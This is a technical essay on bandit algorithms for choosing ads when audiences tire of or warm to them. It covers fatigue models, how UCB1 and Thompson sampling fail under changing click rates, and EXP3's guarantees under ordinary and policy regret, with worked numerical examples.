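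The last row of the table covers people who are tired of all advertising and may click less on every ad, or leave. In *Dynamic Learning of Sequential Choice Bandit Problem under Marketing Fatigue* (2019), too many unwanted messages lead users to unsubscribe or delete the app, after which no message reaches them.

Many real reactions probably fall between the last row and the others, because ads resemble one another. The deployed system in *Fatigue-Aware Ad Creative Selection* accounts for this by counting past views and weighting them by similarity. If a blue creative and a yellow one have a similarity of 0.39, someone who has seen the blue one three times and the yellow one once has a fatigue score of about 3.4 for the blue one.

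### When a simpler model still serves

A steady inflow of new people is the first thing that can preserve the stochastic assumption, but it is enough by itself only if most people see the ad about once or the algorithm has little influence on how often they see it. Suppose everyone visits a site ten times and then leaves, and newcomers replace them at a constant pace. If the site shows ad A at every visit, there are always equal numbers of people at each exposure from first to tenth, and A's click rate stays at 2.23%. If the site alternates A with another ad, everyone sees A five times and its click rate stays at 3.36%. Either rate is constant, but a bandit algorithm changes A's share of the traffic as it learns, which moves the rate from one level towards the other.

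Retargeting, where advertisers show ads to people who have already shown an interest, fits this condition poorly. *Fatigue-Aware Ad Creative Selection* used data from a system that advertised mobile games to lapsed players. Within 24 hours, 47.5% of user-creative pairs occurred more than once, and 64.6% of users saw at least one creative more than once.

A steady inflow of users can still help if the model treats each user's whole visit as a single round. *Fatigue-Aware Bandits for Dependent Click Models* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) models users who arrive one after another and are each shown a sequence of items. An item becomes less attractive the more items of its type came before it in the sequence. The next user starts without that fatigue but has the same tastes and the same discount for repetition, so what the platform learns from one user applies to the next.

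Slow reactions are harmless if the campaign ends before they amount to much. Suppose A's click probability is moving from 5% towards 4% along an exponential curve with $\tau = 60$ days, as in the earlier illustration of the Google curves. After a three-day campaign it is at 4.95%. If ad B has a rate of 4%, A is still the better ad, so ignoring the reaction does no harm. If B's rate is 4.97%, the fall reverses the order, but it hardly matters which ad the site shows. The falls add up, however, if the site repeats the campaign. Twenty such campaigns in a row, aimed at the same people, take A's rate down to about 4.37%, although the rate looks almost stationary during each one.

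The third way out is to record how many times each person has seen each ad and give that count to the algorithm. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which the algorithm sees some information, the context, before each choice. According to Slivkins, click rates may then change over time as long as the observed contexts completely explain the change. They do in the fixed audience, where A's click rate at the fourth exposure is 2.56% in both the first week and the last. A's overall rate falls only because a growing share of showings are later exposures.

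The exposure count has to cover the right period and include every showing, though. If people recover after a week, the total number of showings is a poor substitute for the number in the past seven days. If a third of the visitors whom the site logs as new have in fact seen A five times and cleared their cookies, the click rate for supposed first exposures is 3.88%, and it will drift as that share changes. Even a good count leaves less data for each estimate, because ten ads and ten exposure levels make a hundred click rates to estimate. *Fatigue-Aware Ad Creative Selection* avoids most of this estimation by adding only two coefficients to its click model, one for the fatigue score and one for its square. All creatives share these coefficients, and their fitted values determine whether the model shows wear-in, wear-out or both.

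### Today's showing is tomorrow's context

A complete exposure count may not be enough to choose the next ad, even though it is enough to predict the next click. The standard contextual bandit assumes that the algorithm's choices don't affect which contexts come up later, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes this assumption in the definition. The day of the week satisfies the assumption, but an exposure count doesn't, because showing ad A to someone who has seen it three times raises the count to four. *Learning Personalized Ad Impact via Contextual Reinforcement Learning under Delayed Rewards* (Cheng, Zhao and Xu, 2025) therefore uses "context" for who the customer is and "state" for which ads the customer has seen and when.

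Suppose ad A has a click probability of 5% if the visitor did not see it last time and 2.1% if they did, while ad B always has 2%. Even an algorithm with the correct context and click probabilities will show A at every visit if it always picks the ad that is better now, because 2.1% is more than 2%. After the first visit, it gets clicks on 2.1% of page views. Alternating A and B would average 3.5%, so the algorithm loses 14 clicks per thousand page views for as long as the campaign lasts.

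To avoid this, it has to count the later effects of each choice. With $h$ visits left and a visitor in state $s$, the best achievable total is

$$V_h(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + V_{h-1}(s') \,\right]$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the click probability of ad $a$ and $s'$ is the state that showing it leads to. Take a visitor who saw A last time and has two visits left. Showing A now gives 0.021 expected clicks and leaves the visitor tired, so the last visit gives another 0.021. Showing B gives only 0.02 now but 0.05 from a rested visitor next time, for a total of 0.07 against 0.042.

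Wear-in causes the opposite problem. An ad with a response rate of 1% for its first three showings to a person and 6% afterwards will never get past the first showing if the alternative is a steady 2%. *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory* (Ann, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves that always taking the best current option can lose reward in proportion to the length of the campaign. This holds for either kind of reaction, even when the algorithm knows the true parameters.

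Planning needs better data than prediction does. A model that treats differences between frequent and rare visitors as fatigue can still predict clicks well for the people who do reach a tenth exposure, but it may be badly wrong about how another showing would affect someone else. The number of states can also become unmanageable, since ten ads and a memory of the last five choices produce 100,000 states. One advantage over many other planning problems, which Liu and Jia exploit, is that the site knows exactly how each showing changes the exposure history, so it only has to learn how people respond.

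Planning is unnecessary when each ad wears out only through its own showings and never recovers. Seznec and colleagues note that in this case, always showing the ad with the highest current click probability is optimal for someone who knows those probabilities. In the running example, with B at a constant 3%, the site should show A to a person three times, at click probabilities of 5%, 4% and 3.2%, and then switch to B. Waiting doesn't change A's click probability, so the site loses nothing by taking the best showings first.

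This breaks down when an ad's click rate also depends on the date. For example, a campaign of a million page views might have a Christmas ad that draws 3% in the first half and nothing afterwards, and a general ad that draws 5% for its first 500,000 showings and nothing after that. Always showing the ad with the higher current rate uses up the general ad in the first half and gets 25,000 clicks. Showing the Christmas ad first and saving the general one gets 40,000. But if the general ad never wears out, saving it loses 10,000 clicks, and the site can't find out whether it wears out until Christmas is over. Seznec and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that, when rewards can decay both with time and with repeated showings, every algorithm has a worst case in which its regret is at least about $T/8$, for rewards between 0 and 1.

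### Reactions that keep the ranking and reactions that reverse it

If people tire of ads in general, the better ad may well stay better. Suppose ad A's click rate starts at 5% and ad B's at 4%, and this fatigue lowers both by one percentage point. A still leads by one point. *Tsallis-INF* (2018) calls this situation "stochastically constrained", meaning that the expected difference between any two arms stays fixed, while their averages may change and may depend on past choices. Some algorithms keep strong guarantees under this condition.

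If fatigue instead halves every click rate, A still leads B by 2.5% to 2%, but the gap shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.5. *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (2023) gives each arm a fixed inherent reward and multiplies whichever reward the algorithm collects by a single state that depends on all earlier choices.

The ad with the higher click rate may not make the best campaign, even if its lead over the other ad stays fixed. Suppose A is a sensational ad, and months of seeing it make people distrust the site's ads, which lowers both ads' click rates by two percentage points. A campaign of A then falls from 5% to 3%, while a campaign of B, which does no such harm, stays at 4%. A still beats B by one point at every page view, so A has lower ordinary regret, but B has lower policy regret over a long enough campaign. This is a practical concern too, because Google found that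 people's willingness to click depends on the quality of the ads they saw earlier.

Exogenous change can also be common to all arms or specific to one. *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (2022) simulates a week-long test in which an arm's average on a given day is the sum of an effect of the arm, an effect of the day that all arms share, and a remainder specific to that arm on that day. If the remainders are small, an experimenter may be able to drop very poor arms early in the week, but if they are large, an arm's poor result on Monday is little evidence of how it will perform on Saturday.

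Fatigue with one ad works like a large remainder, except that the algorithm causes it. Suppose that showing A has no effect on B. A is then the better ad for someone who has seen neither, at 5% against 4%, but the worse one for someone who has seen A twice and never seen B, at 3.2% against 4%. In an audience that has seen A five times and never seen B, the next showing of A yields 1.64%, less than half of B's 4%, even though A's average so far is 3.36%.

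*Influential Bandits* (Sato and Ito, 2025) covers both extremes and the cases in between with a table that gives, for each pair of arms, how much choosing one adds to the loss of the other. The reaction is common to all arms if every entry is the same, and specific to each arm if only the entries for an arm's effect on itself differ from zero. An entry can also be negative, as when a comedy renews people's appetite for horror films. The model describes advertising imperfectly, because its effects add up without bound, whereas a click probability must stay between 0 and 1, and they never fade with time alone.

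A click log makes a reaction shared by both ads look specific to one. If showing A lowers the response to both ads, the log records A's decline, but the estimate for B still rests on people who were not yet fatigued when they saw it. Sato and Ito build an example from this problem in which a standard algorithm keeps returning to the wrong arm, even though the data contain no noise. To find out which kind of reaction it faces, a site has to vary at random how often people see A, then show B both to people who have seen A many times and to people who have not. If B does worse in the first group, the fatigue has spread beyond A.

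## How do stochastic algorithms go wrong when customers react?

UCB1 and Thompson sampling ignore the order of an ad's clicks. When people's responses change because of the ads they have seen, the ad's totals mix earlier and later responses, so the algorithm can keep losing clicks long after the change appears in its log.

### Averages that mix old and new clicks

Suppose ad A gets clicks on 6% of its first 1,000 showings and on 2% afterwards. Ad B always gets 4%, and the site knows this. Ideally it would show A 1,000 times and then switch to B. Instead it follows a simple rule and shows A for as long as A's average to date is above 4%. Leaving luck aside, A's average after $n$ showings, for $n$ above 1,000, is

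$$\frac{60 + 0.02\,(n - 1000)}{n} = 0.02 + \frac{40}{n}$$

This falls to 4% at showing 2,000. The rule therefore shows A 1,000 more times than it should. Each extra showing gets 0.02 fewer clicks than B would have, so the rule loses 20 clicks.

The delay is exactly as long as the good period, because B's rate is halfway between A's old rate and its new one. If A stays good for $m$ showings, its average reaches 4% at showing $2m$. In a campaign of $T$ page views where A is good for the first half, the rule never switches and loses $0.02 \times T/2 = T/100$ clicks. That is 1,000 clicks in a campaign of 100,000 page views and 10,000 in a campaign of a million. Theorists call this linear regret, and it is the worst possible growth rate, since the algorithm loses as much per page view in a long campaign as in a short one.

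The length of the delay depends on B's rate. With B at 3%, the rule switches at showing 4,000 and wastes 30 clicks. With B at 5%, it switches at about showing 1,333 and wastes 10. In every case it switches when A has lost its entire earlier lead in clicks over B, so comparing the rule with showing B throughout would reveal no loss.

The example covers only pooled averages. UCB1 adds a bonus to the average, and for an ad with 1,000 showings at page view 2,000 the bonus is about 0.12, three times B's 4% click rate. After so few page views, UCB1 would still be showing the two ads fairly evenly. Thompson sampling behaves more like the simple rule. After 1,500 showings A has about 70 clicks, and a draw from the matching distribution, Beta(71, 1431), is above 4% about nine times in ten, although A's true rate has been 2% for the last 500 showings.

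UCB1 has the same problem when the arms' rewards differ enough for its averages to affect which arm it chooses. In *Rotting Bandits*, Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017) simulated 30,000 rounds with two arms. One arm's average reward was always 0.5, and the other's was 1 for its first 7,500 showings and 0.4 after that. UCB1 had the highest regret in all 100 runs. The other algorithms were two versions of UCB that discount or discard old observations, and one designed for arms whose rewards decline with use.

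Most of this follows from the arithmetic of the simple rule. The worn-out arm's average would take 45,000 showings to fall to 0.5, more than the whole simulation has. A site that followed the averages alone would never switch, and would collect 16,500 out of a possible 18,750. UCB1's bonus gives the steady arm some showings and recovers part of the difference. The test is harsh because Levine and colleagues chose this abrupt drop to show the danger of relying on all past rewards.

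Pooled averages can also mislead when two ads ran on different mixtures of good and bad days. *Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes a marketing test in which Thompson sampling sent most of the traffic to message A after day 8, even though message B had the higher response rate on most days. To see how this can happen, suppose A gets 5% and B 6% on a good day, and A gets 2% and B 3% on a bad day. If A has 8,000 showings on the good day and 2,000 on the bad one, and B has the reverse, A's pooled average is 4.4% and B's is 3.6%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It requires response rates to change and traffic shares to change with them, and bandit algorithms change traffic shares by design. If an audience gradually tires of all ads, the pooled averages favor the ad that ran most while people were fresh.

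### Certainty about an old click rate

UCB1's bonus and the width of Thompson sampling's distributions measure how much an ad's observed average could differ by chance from a fixed click rate. They don't account for changes in the click rate itself, and old showings shrink them as much as recent ones do.

Suppose an ad has been shown a million times, with a click rate of 6%. Its UCB1 bonus is about half a percentage point, so the algorithm in effect treats the true rate as lying between 5.5% and 6.5%. If the audience then tires of the ad, the true rate might drop to 2%, far below that range. After another 100,000 showings at that rate, the average is still above 5.6%, and the range around it has narrowed slightly.

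Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) call this effect of old data "belief inertia" in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, and work out how much damage a single change can do to several standard algorithms. One is ε-greedy, which shows a random ad with probability ε and otherwise shows the ad with the best average. In their example, ad 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, while ad 2 gives 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. By halfway, ad 2 has a record of zeros from its random showings. It needs an equal number of ones before its average reaches 0.5, and until then only random showings can supply them. The ones arrive at the same rate as the zeros did, so there is at least an even chance that the second half is too short for ad 2 to catch up. Raising ε doesn't help, because the zeros also accumulate faster. The regret, measured against the best ad at each moment, is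 at least $T/8$ for every ε.

The example for UCB is more surprising. All arms give zero reward at first, so the algorithm shows them in turn. Then arm 1 starts to give a reward of 1 and the others a small reward. With two arms and a million page views, suppose the change comes after 30,000 page views and arm 2 now gives 0.043. If UCB happens to show arm 2 next, arm 2's average rises by more than its bonus falls. Arm 2 now has the higher score, so UCB shows it again. This repeats for the remaining 970,000 page views, although arm 1 would have given more than twenty times the reward.

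This example works only if rewards aren't random. If arm 2's rewards were clicks, with a probability of 4.3%, its first showing after the change would usually bring no click. UCB would then switch to arm 1, get a click and stay there. The result therefore shows how bad one change can be, but gives little indication of how often it would be that bad in advertising. The changes also come at a fixed time, regardless of what the algorithm has shown. Still, an ad that people had tired of and are ready to see again would leave the same kind of record, a long series of poor results that no longer applies.

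### Changes in an ad that hardly runs

When people tire of the ad a site is showing, the log records the drop in response, although the ad's average dilutes it with earlier results. The site collects no data on an ad while it rests, so the log doesn't show if that ad has recovered.

With click rates of 5% for A and 4% for B, an efficient algorithm shows B about 600 times in the second half of a campaign of ten million page views, or once in every 8,000. Now suppose B's rate rises to 6% for 100,000 page views. The algorithm shows B about 12 times in that period, which produces an average of 0.7 clicks instead of 0.5. The site misses about 1,000 clicks because it keeps showing A, and no statistical method could detect the change from 12 showings of B.

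Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, generalize this. Any algorithm with logarithmic regret under fixed click rates has worst-case regret of at least order $T/\log T$ when the rates can change abruptly. This is because such an algorithm shows a weaker ad only about $\log T$ times. If we divide the campaign into about $\log T$ equal stretches, at least one contains only a few showings of that ad. If the ad becomes the best one during that stretch alone, the algorithm's data look almost the same as they would have without the change. It therefore makes almost the same choices and loses clicks throughout the stretch, which is about $T/\log T$ page views long.

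Regret of order $T/\log T$ is close to linear. Garivier and Moulines also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{T}$ when abrupt changes are possible, but $\sqrt{T}$ is far less than $T/\log T$. These algorithms are attractive because their regret is very low in a calm market. They achieve this by collecting almost no data on the ads they have rejected, so their regret can be high when the market changes. The $T/\log T$ result concerns changes at the worst possible moment, though, and an audience has no reason to recover at exactly that moment.

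### Choices that line up with the changes

UCB1 involves no chance once the past clicks are known. Anyone with the log and the formula can work out which ad comes next. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2020), in *Bandits with Adversarial Scaling*, explain how an environment can exploit this. In their model, the click probability of ad $a$ at page view $t$ is

$$\mu_t(a) = q_t\,\theta(a)$$

where $\theta(a)$ is the fixed quality of the ad and $q_t$, between 0 and 1, is how inclined the current visitor is to click on anything. The algorithm never observes $q_t$. An adversary can set $q_t$ to 0 whenever UCB1 is about to show the best ad and to 1 otherwise. The best ad then never gets a click, so UCB1 shows weaker ads nearly all the time and has linear regret. The same attack works on any rule that chooses without randomness.

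Real customers don't coordinate like this, but a regular pattern in their behavior can have a similar effect. Suppose every visit has two page views, and people click on the first ad they see 5% of the time and the second 2.5%, even though the two ads are equally good. UCB1 tends to alternate between ads with similar records, because each showing lowers that ad's bonus. If A falls on the first page of each visit and B on the second, A looks twice as good as B. Choosing by coin flip at every page view would give both ads an average of 3.75%. Thompson sampling's randomness mostly avoids such coincidences, but it doesn't remove old clicks from the averages.

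### Losing although the best ad never changes

In the experiments for *Tsallis-INF*, Zimmert and Seldin tested whether stochastic algorithms can go wrong even when the best ad stays the same. They kept the gap between the best arm and the others fixed at Δ while the general level of rewards switched between good and bad phases. In good phases the best arm's average reward was 1 and the others' was $1-\Delta$. In bad phases these fell to Δ and 0. Each phase was 1.6 times as long as the one before. They tried several gaps and numbers of arms, repeated each experiment 100 times and ran the algorithms for up to ten million rounds.

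The best arm in the first phase stayed the best for the rest of the experiment, but UCB1 and Thompson sampling still had almost linear regret. They were the only algorithms tested that were built purely for fixed distributions. The shifts hardly affected the others, including EXP3 and Zimmert and Seldin's own algorithm.

The likely reason is a milder version of the trap that Mendelson and Tadmor built for UCB. During a bad phase the best arm's average falls, so the algorithm tries the others, gets low rewards from them too, and keeps switching. By the end of the phase all the averages are close together. When good rewards return, the average of any arm the algorithm shows starts to rise. A weaker arm's average rises fastest because it is based on fewer showings. Suppose two averages stand at 0.5 when a good phase begins, and the arms now give rewards of 1 and 0.9. If the weaker arm gets ahead,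 its average climbs towards 0.9 while the best arm's stays at 0.5 because the algorithm has stopped showing it. Since the latest phase makes up about three eighths of all the rounds so far, a mistake that lasts for one phase loses a fixed share of the total reward.

These swings cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1, far more than fatigue could change the click rate of a banner ad that starts at 5%. They also follow a schedule and don't depend on the algorithm's choices. The experiment is strong evidence that UCB1 and Thompson sampling can go wrong even when the ranking is stable, but we can't use it to estimate how much a real campaign would lose.

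The scaling model also keeps the ranking of ads fixed, since $q_t$ multiplies every ad's quality by the same number. Even so, *Bandits with Adversarial Scaling* simulates two settings in which well-known algorithms do badly.

In the simpler setting, click rates are fixed but very low, at 0.5% and 0.1%. UCB and several other algorithms did worse here than with higher rates, although the better ad was clicked five times as often as the other. Thompson sampling coped well. The regret bounds of the algorithms that struggled grow like $\log T/\Delta$, and here $1/\Delta$ is 250. A bound that accounts for the low click rates multiplies this by the better ad's rate, which gives only 1.25. If fatigue halves click rates of 5% and 4%, the gap between them also halves, and UCB1's upper bound on showings of the weaker ad quadruples. In a campaign of ten million page views, it rises from about 1.3 million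 to 5.2 million. Each such showing now loses half as many clicks, so the bound on lost clicks doubles.

All but two of the algorithms performed very badly in one simulation of a cold start, in which nobody clicks on anything for a while. In the simulation, $q_t$ was 0 for the first ten million rounds, after which the two arms gave rewards of 0.5 and 0.8. The two exceptions adjust to the rewards they have collected rather than to the number of rounds that have passed.

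Ten million empty rounds is an extreme case, but just 25 still affected Thompson sampling over the next 30,000 rounds. A short calculation makes this plausible. After 25 page views without a click, each of the two ads has about 12 failures, and the algorithm's distribution for its click rate is roughly Beta(1, 13). Suppose the 50% ad gets the first few clicks and its estimate climbs to about 50%. A draw for the 80% ad, still from Beta(1, 13), exceeds 0.5 with probability $0.5^{13}$, or about one in 8,000. The 80% ad may therefore not be shown again for thousands of page views.

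Lykouris et al. point out that this can happen without an adversary, for example when customers don't yet know the product, which resembles wear-in. If people ignore every new ad at first, Thompson sampling can treat those early showings as evidence about the ads' quality and become overconfident early on.

### Settling for an ad that is good enough

A site could make its task easier by looking for any ad with a click rate above some threshold $S$ instead of the best ad. Economists call this satisficing. The site's regret is then zero while the current ad meets the threshold, and otherwise it is the shortfall. If click rates are fixed and at least one ad is above the threshold, known algorithms keep total regret below a constant, however long the campaign, which is better than logarithmic regret.

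The constant regret bound no longer holds if the rates change even once at an unknown time. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, divide a campaign into $L$ segments with fixed rates in each. They prove that the best achievable regret is of order $L \log T$ when $L$ is at least 2. Their hard cases have two arms, with rates $S + \Delta$ and $S - \Delta$, that swap rates when a segment ends.

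The $\log T$ arises because the algorithm must tell a real change from bad luck. An ad above the threshold will sometimes have a run of poor results, and the longer the campaign, the longer the worst run will be. To avoid abandoning a good ad, the algorithm has to wait through a run of about $\log T/\Delta^2$ poor results before it reacts. When the change is real, the algorithm loses $\Delta$ on each of those results.

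This lower bound applies to every algorithm, not just UCB1. It is much milder than linear regret, because doubling the campaign adds only a fixed amount for each segment. Constant regret is still possible, however, if one ad always stays above the threshold and no ad drops from above it to below it. An ad that improves with repetition meets the second condition, but one that wears out past the threshold violates it. The theorem assumes rates that change with time, not with showings, so it applies to these ads only by analogy. Still, the site would have the same difficulty telling wear-out from an unlucky week.

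### When these algorithms still do well

A shared fall in click rates is often harmless if the better ad stays better. Suppose ad A has been shown 9,000 times with a 5% click rate and ad B 1,000 times with a 4% click rate, and fatigue then lowers both rates by 1.5 percentage points. Once A's average falls to 4%, a rule that shows the ad with the higher average switches to B. But B's click rate is now 2.5%, and because its average rests on so few showings, it drops quickly and the rule returns to A. By the time A has had 135,000 showings and its average is 3.6%, the rule has shown B only about 364 more times and lost fewer than four clicks by doing so. Falling rewards lead a rule like this to check the alternatives, whereas in the experiments with shifting levels the danger came when rewards rose again.

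An algorithm can handle even large swings in both directions if it compares the ads over the same period. Successive elimination shows all the remaining ads equally often and drops an ad when the data make it clear that another is better. The version in *Random Shuffling and Resets for the Non-stationary Stochastic Bandit Problem* (2016) shows each remaining ad once per round in a random order, so that no ad gets all the good moments. It works with changing rewards as long as the best ad keeps a positive average lead over each of the others. *Decentralized Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) states this condition for a version with several cooperating players. In *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024), the regret bound for a similar method depends only on the gaps between the ads' rewards, so changes that move all the rewards together do not affect the bound.

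Elimination is much less suited to cases where customers tire of individual ads. The comparison is fair while the ads are shown equally often, but then the winner gets all the traffic and starts to wear out. If the algorithm has permanently dropped the other ads, it has nothing to switch to.

Slow change is the other favorable case. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026), which adds a change detector to ordinary bandit algorithms, explains that slow drift can look like no change over an algorithm's recent observations. UCB1 averages over all its observations, so the change must be slow relative to the whole campaign. If A's rate falls steadily by a total of $\delta$, its average is $\delta/2$ above its current rate. A rule that chooses by averages makes a mistake only when B's rate lies between A's average and its current rate, so it loses at most $\delta/2$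 per page view. For a fall from 5% to 4.8%, the loss is at most one click per thousand page views.

Rates may have to change very slowly for an algorithm to do as well as it could with fixed rates. *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits* (2022) covers a site with an endless supply of new ads, each of whose reward may fall by up to $\varrho$ with every showing. The worst-case lower bound on regret is the same as for fixed rates only if $\varrho$ is at most of order $T^{-3/2}$. For $T$ = 1 million page views, this is about a billionth per showing, so even an ad shown for the entire campaign would lose only about 0.1 percentage points.

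UCB1 can still perform competitively under faster wear-out if all the ads wear out gradually. Besides their abrupt case, Levine and colleagues simulated ten arms whose rewards fell slightly after every 100 showings. When the rewards fell towards zero, UCB1 did about as well as discounted UCB, which won 55 of 100 runs, and it beat sliding-window UCB, which uses only recent observations, in 85. When the rewards fell towards different constants, the three algorithms showed no significant difference.

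The near-tie with discounted UCB is less informative than it looks, because the tuned algorithm was almost the same as UCB1. Levine and colleagues tuned the discount for each case and in these two settled on 0.999999 per round, which leaves an observation with 97% of its weight after 30,000 rounds. Still, their search included faster forgetting, which gave no benefit.

Pooled averages do less harm here because they are too high for every arm. If an arm's reward after $n$ showings is roughly proportional to $n^{-\theta}$, its average is about $1/(1-\theta)$ times its current reward. The simulations used values of $\theta$ from 0.1 to 0.4, so in the version where rewards fell towards zero, the averages were about 1.1 to 1.7 times the current rewards. This distorts the comparison between arms only moderately, but the algorithm designed for arms that wear out still beat UCB1 in 98 of 100 runs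 in that version and 97 of 100 in the other.

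## What do worst-case algorithms guarantee when the audience reacts?

Worst-case algorithms make no assumption about how clicks arise. The standard one, EXP3 (exponential weights for exploration and exploitation), has a regret bound that holds for any sequence of rewards, including those from an audience that reacts to the ads it has seen. But the bound is on ordinary regret, which is a poor measure of a campaign when people react. Guarantees for policy regret exist only for some kinds of reaction, and the best-known guarantee is too weak to be useful in a campaign of ordinary size.

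### How EXP3 chooses an ad

EXP3 works with losses, so a page view without a click costs 1 and a click costs 0. It keeps an estimate $\tilde L_{a,t}$ of the total loss each ad would have had so far, and it repeats these steps at every page view $t$:

1. Draw an ad at random, with probability $p_{a,t}$ for ad $a$. At the first page view, each of the $K$ ads has probability $1/K$.
2. Estimate the loss of every ad. For the ad on the page, the estimate is $\tilde\ell_{a,t} = \ell_{a,t}/p_{a,t}$, and for all the others it is zero. Add these estimates to the running totals.
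3. Set the probabilities for the next page view to

$$p_{a,t+1} = \frac{\exp(-\eta \tilde L_{a,t})}{\sum_{b} \exp(-\eta \tilde L_{b,t})}$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ controls how strongly past losses count against an ad.

The random draw is essential, because for any rule without randomness, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi construct losses that make its regret at least $T/2$. The ad the rule is about to show always has a loss of 1, while either ad 1 or ad 2 has a loss of 0. The rule never gets a click, but one of those two ads would have been clicked on at least half of the page views. This construction fails against EXP3 because nobody can tell in advance which ad it will draw.

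Dividing by the probability corrects for the fact that EXP3 sees an ad's loss only when it shows that ad. Suppose A currently has a probability of 80% and B of 20%, and the next visitor would not click on either. EXP3 shows B one time in five and then records a loss of 5 for it. The other four times it records 0. The average is 1, which is B's true loss. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde\ell_{a,t}] = p_{a,t}\cdot\frac{\ell_{a,t}}{p_{a,t}} + (1-p_{a,t})\cdot 0 = \ell_{a,t}$$

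so the estimate is unbiased. The only randomness in this calculation is the current draw, so the result holds whatever happened earlier and doesn't require a constant click rate.

With two ads and 2,000 page views, the learning rate that gives the best bound is about 0.019. At that rate, if EXP3 shows B and gets no click, B's probability drops from 20% to 18.6%. If it shows A and gets no click, A's probability drops only from 80% to 79.6%. But A is shown four times as often, so if nobody ever clicks, its smaller drops roughly cancel B's larger ones, and EXP3 doesn't penalize A just for running more. A click adds nothing to any total, so the probabilities stay the same.

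### Why ordinary regret grows like √T

The proof tracks $W_t$, the average of $\exp(-\eta \tilde L_{a,t})$ over all ads. This average starts at 1 and shrinks as losses accumulate.

$W_T$ can't be too small if some ad did well, because an average of $K$ positive numbers is at least $1/K$ times any one of them. For every ad $k$, therefore, $\ln W_T \ge -\eta \tilde L_{k,T} - \ln K$. On the other hand, $W_t$ must shrink whenever EXP3 itself loses. Since $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ for $x \ge 0$,

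$$\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} \le -\eta\,\ell_{a_t,t} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_a p_{a,t}\,\tilde\ell_{a,t}^{\,2}$$

The last sum averages at most $K$. For each ad the estimate is nonzero with probability $p_{a,t}$, and its square is then at most $1/p_{a,t}^2$, so the ad contributes at most $p_{a,t}\cdot p_{a,t}/p_{a,t}^2 = 1$ on average. Adding up over the campaign and combining the two bounds on $W_T$ gives

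$$\bar R_T \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta K T}{2}$$

EXP3 shifts away from bad ads slowly if $\eta$ is small and overreacts to noisy estimates if $\eta$ is large. The best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$, which makes the bound $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$.

For ten ads and a million page views, this is about 6,790 clicks. For two ads and ten million page views, it is about 5,270, compared with the 500,000 clicks that an ad with a 5% click rate would get. No algorithm can guarantee a much slower growth rate. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that for every algorithm there is a set of fixed click probabilities on which its pseudo-regret is at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$. Most sets of click probabilities are easier than these worst cases, and on those EXP3 loses clicks by being more cautious than necessary.

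These figures are for pseudo-regret. EXP3's reward estimates for an ad it rarely shows can be very large, so its regret in any one campaign may be far from the average. A variant called Exp3.P slightly inflates its reward estimates and shows ads chosen uniformly at random on a small share of page views, about 0.5% in a campaign with ten ads and a million page views. Its expected regret in that campaign is at most about 26,800 clicks, even if the audience reacts.

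### What EXP3's bound compares with

EXP3's bound survives a reacting audience because each page view begins with the past already settled. People have reacted to whatever the site has shown them, and each ad has some loss at that moment. The proof needs nothing more. But the comparison is then between the ad EXP3 drew and another ad at the same moment, after the same history. Let $h_t$ be the list of ads the site has shown before page view $t$, and let $f_t(h_t, a)$ be the loss if it then shows ad $a$. With $a_t$ for the ad EXP3 draws, ordinary regret against ad $y$ is

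$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t(h_t, a_t) - f_t(h_t, y)\right]$$

Policy regret uses a different history in the second term, $h_t^y$, in which the site has shown only $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t(h_t, a_t) - f_t(h_t^y, y)\right]$$

A simple averaging rule was slow to switch between the two ads in the earlier example. Ad A gets clicks on 6% of its first 1,000 showings and 2% afterwards, while ad B always gets 4%. The table compares four campaigns of 2,000 page views using these ads, ignoring random variation.

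| Campaign | Clicks | "Always A" after the actual history | "Always B" after the actual history | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 80 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| A 1,000 times, then B | 100 | 80 | 80 | −20 | −20 |
| B 1,000 times, then A | 100 | 120 | 80 | 20 | −20 |

The figure of 120 clicks is calculated by giving A a 6% click rate at all 2,000 page views, because at no point in those campaigns has the audience tired of A. A site that actually showed A throughout would get only 80 clicks. The two campaigns that use both ads each earn 100 clicks, but their ordinary regrets differ by 40.

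Policy regret accounts for how the audience would have reacted to a different choice of ads, but it still compares a campaign only with showing a single ad throughout. "Always A" has zero regret by both measures, yet it earns 20 clicks fewer than a campaign that uses both ads. An algorithm can therefore match the best single ad and still miss all the gains from rotation. To count that loss, the benchmark has to include campaigns that switch ads. If it allows one switch, the policy regret of "always A" is 20.

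Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can also lower its ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad. If an ad is so irritating that nobody clicks on anything at the next page view, a site that always shows it gets almost no clicks. Its ordinary regret is still at most one click, because after the first page view the annoyed audience wouldn't have clicked on any other ad either.

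An algorithm sometimes cannot have both low ordinary regret and low policy regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove this with an environment that remembers the last two choices. If those choices were the same, repeating that choice earns 1/2 and changing it earns 1. If they differed, every choice earns 0. Over 1,000 rounds, always choosing A earns about 500. No other constant choice does better, so its policy regret is about zero. But switching to B in any round after the second would have earned 1, so its ordinary regret is about 500. Alternating between A and B earns practically nothing. Its ordinary regret is also practically zero, because once the last two choices differ, no other choice would have earned more. But its policy regret is about 500, because always choosing A would have earned that much.

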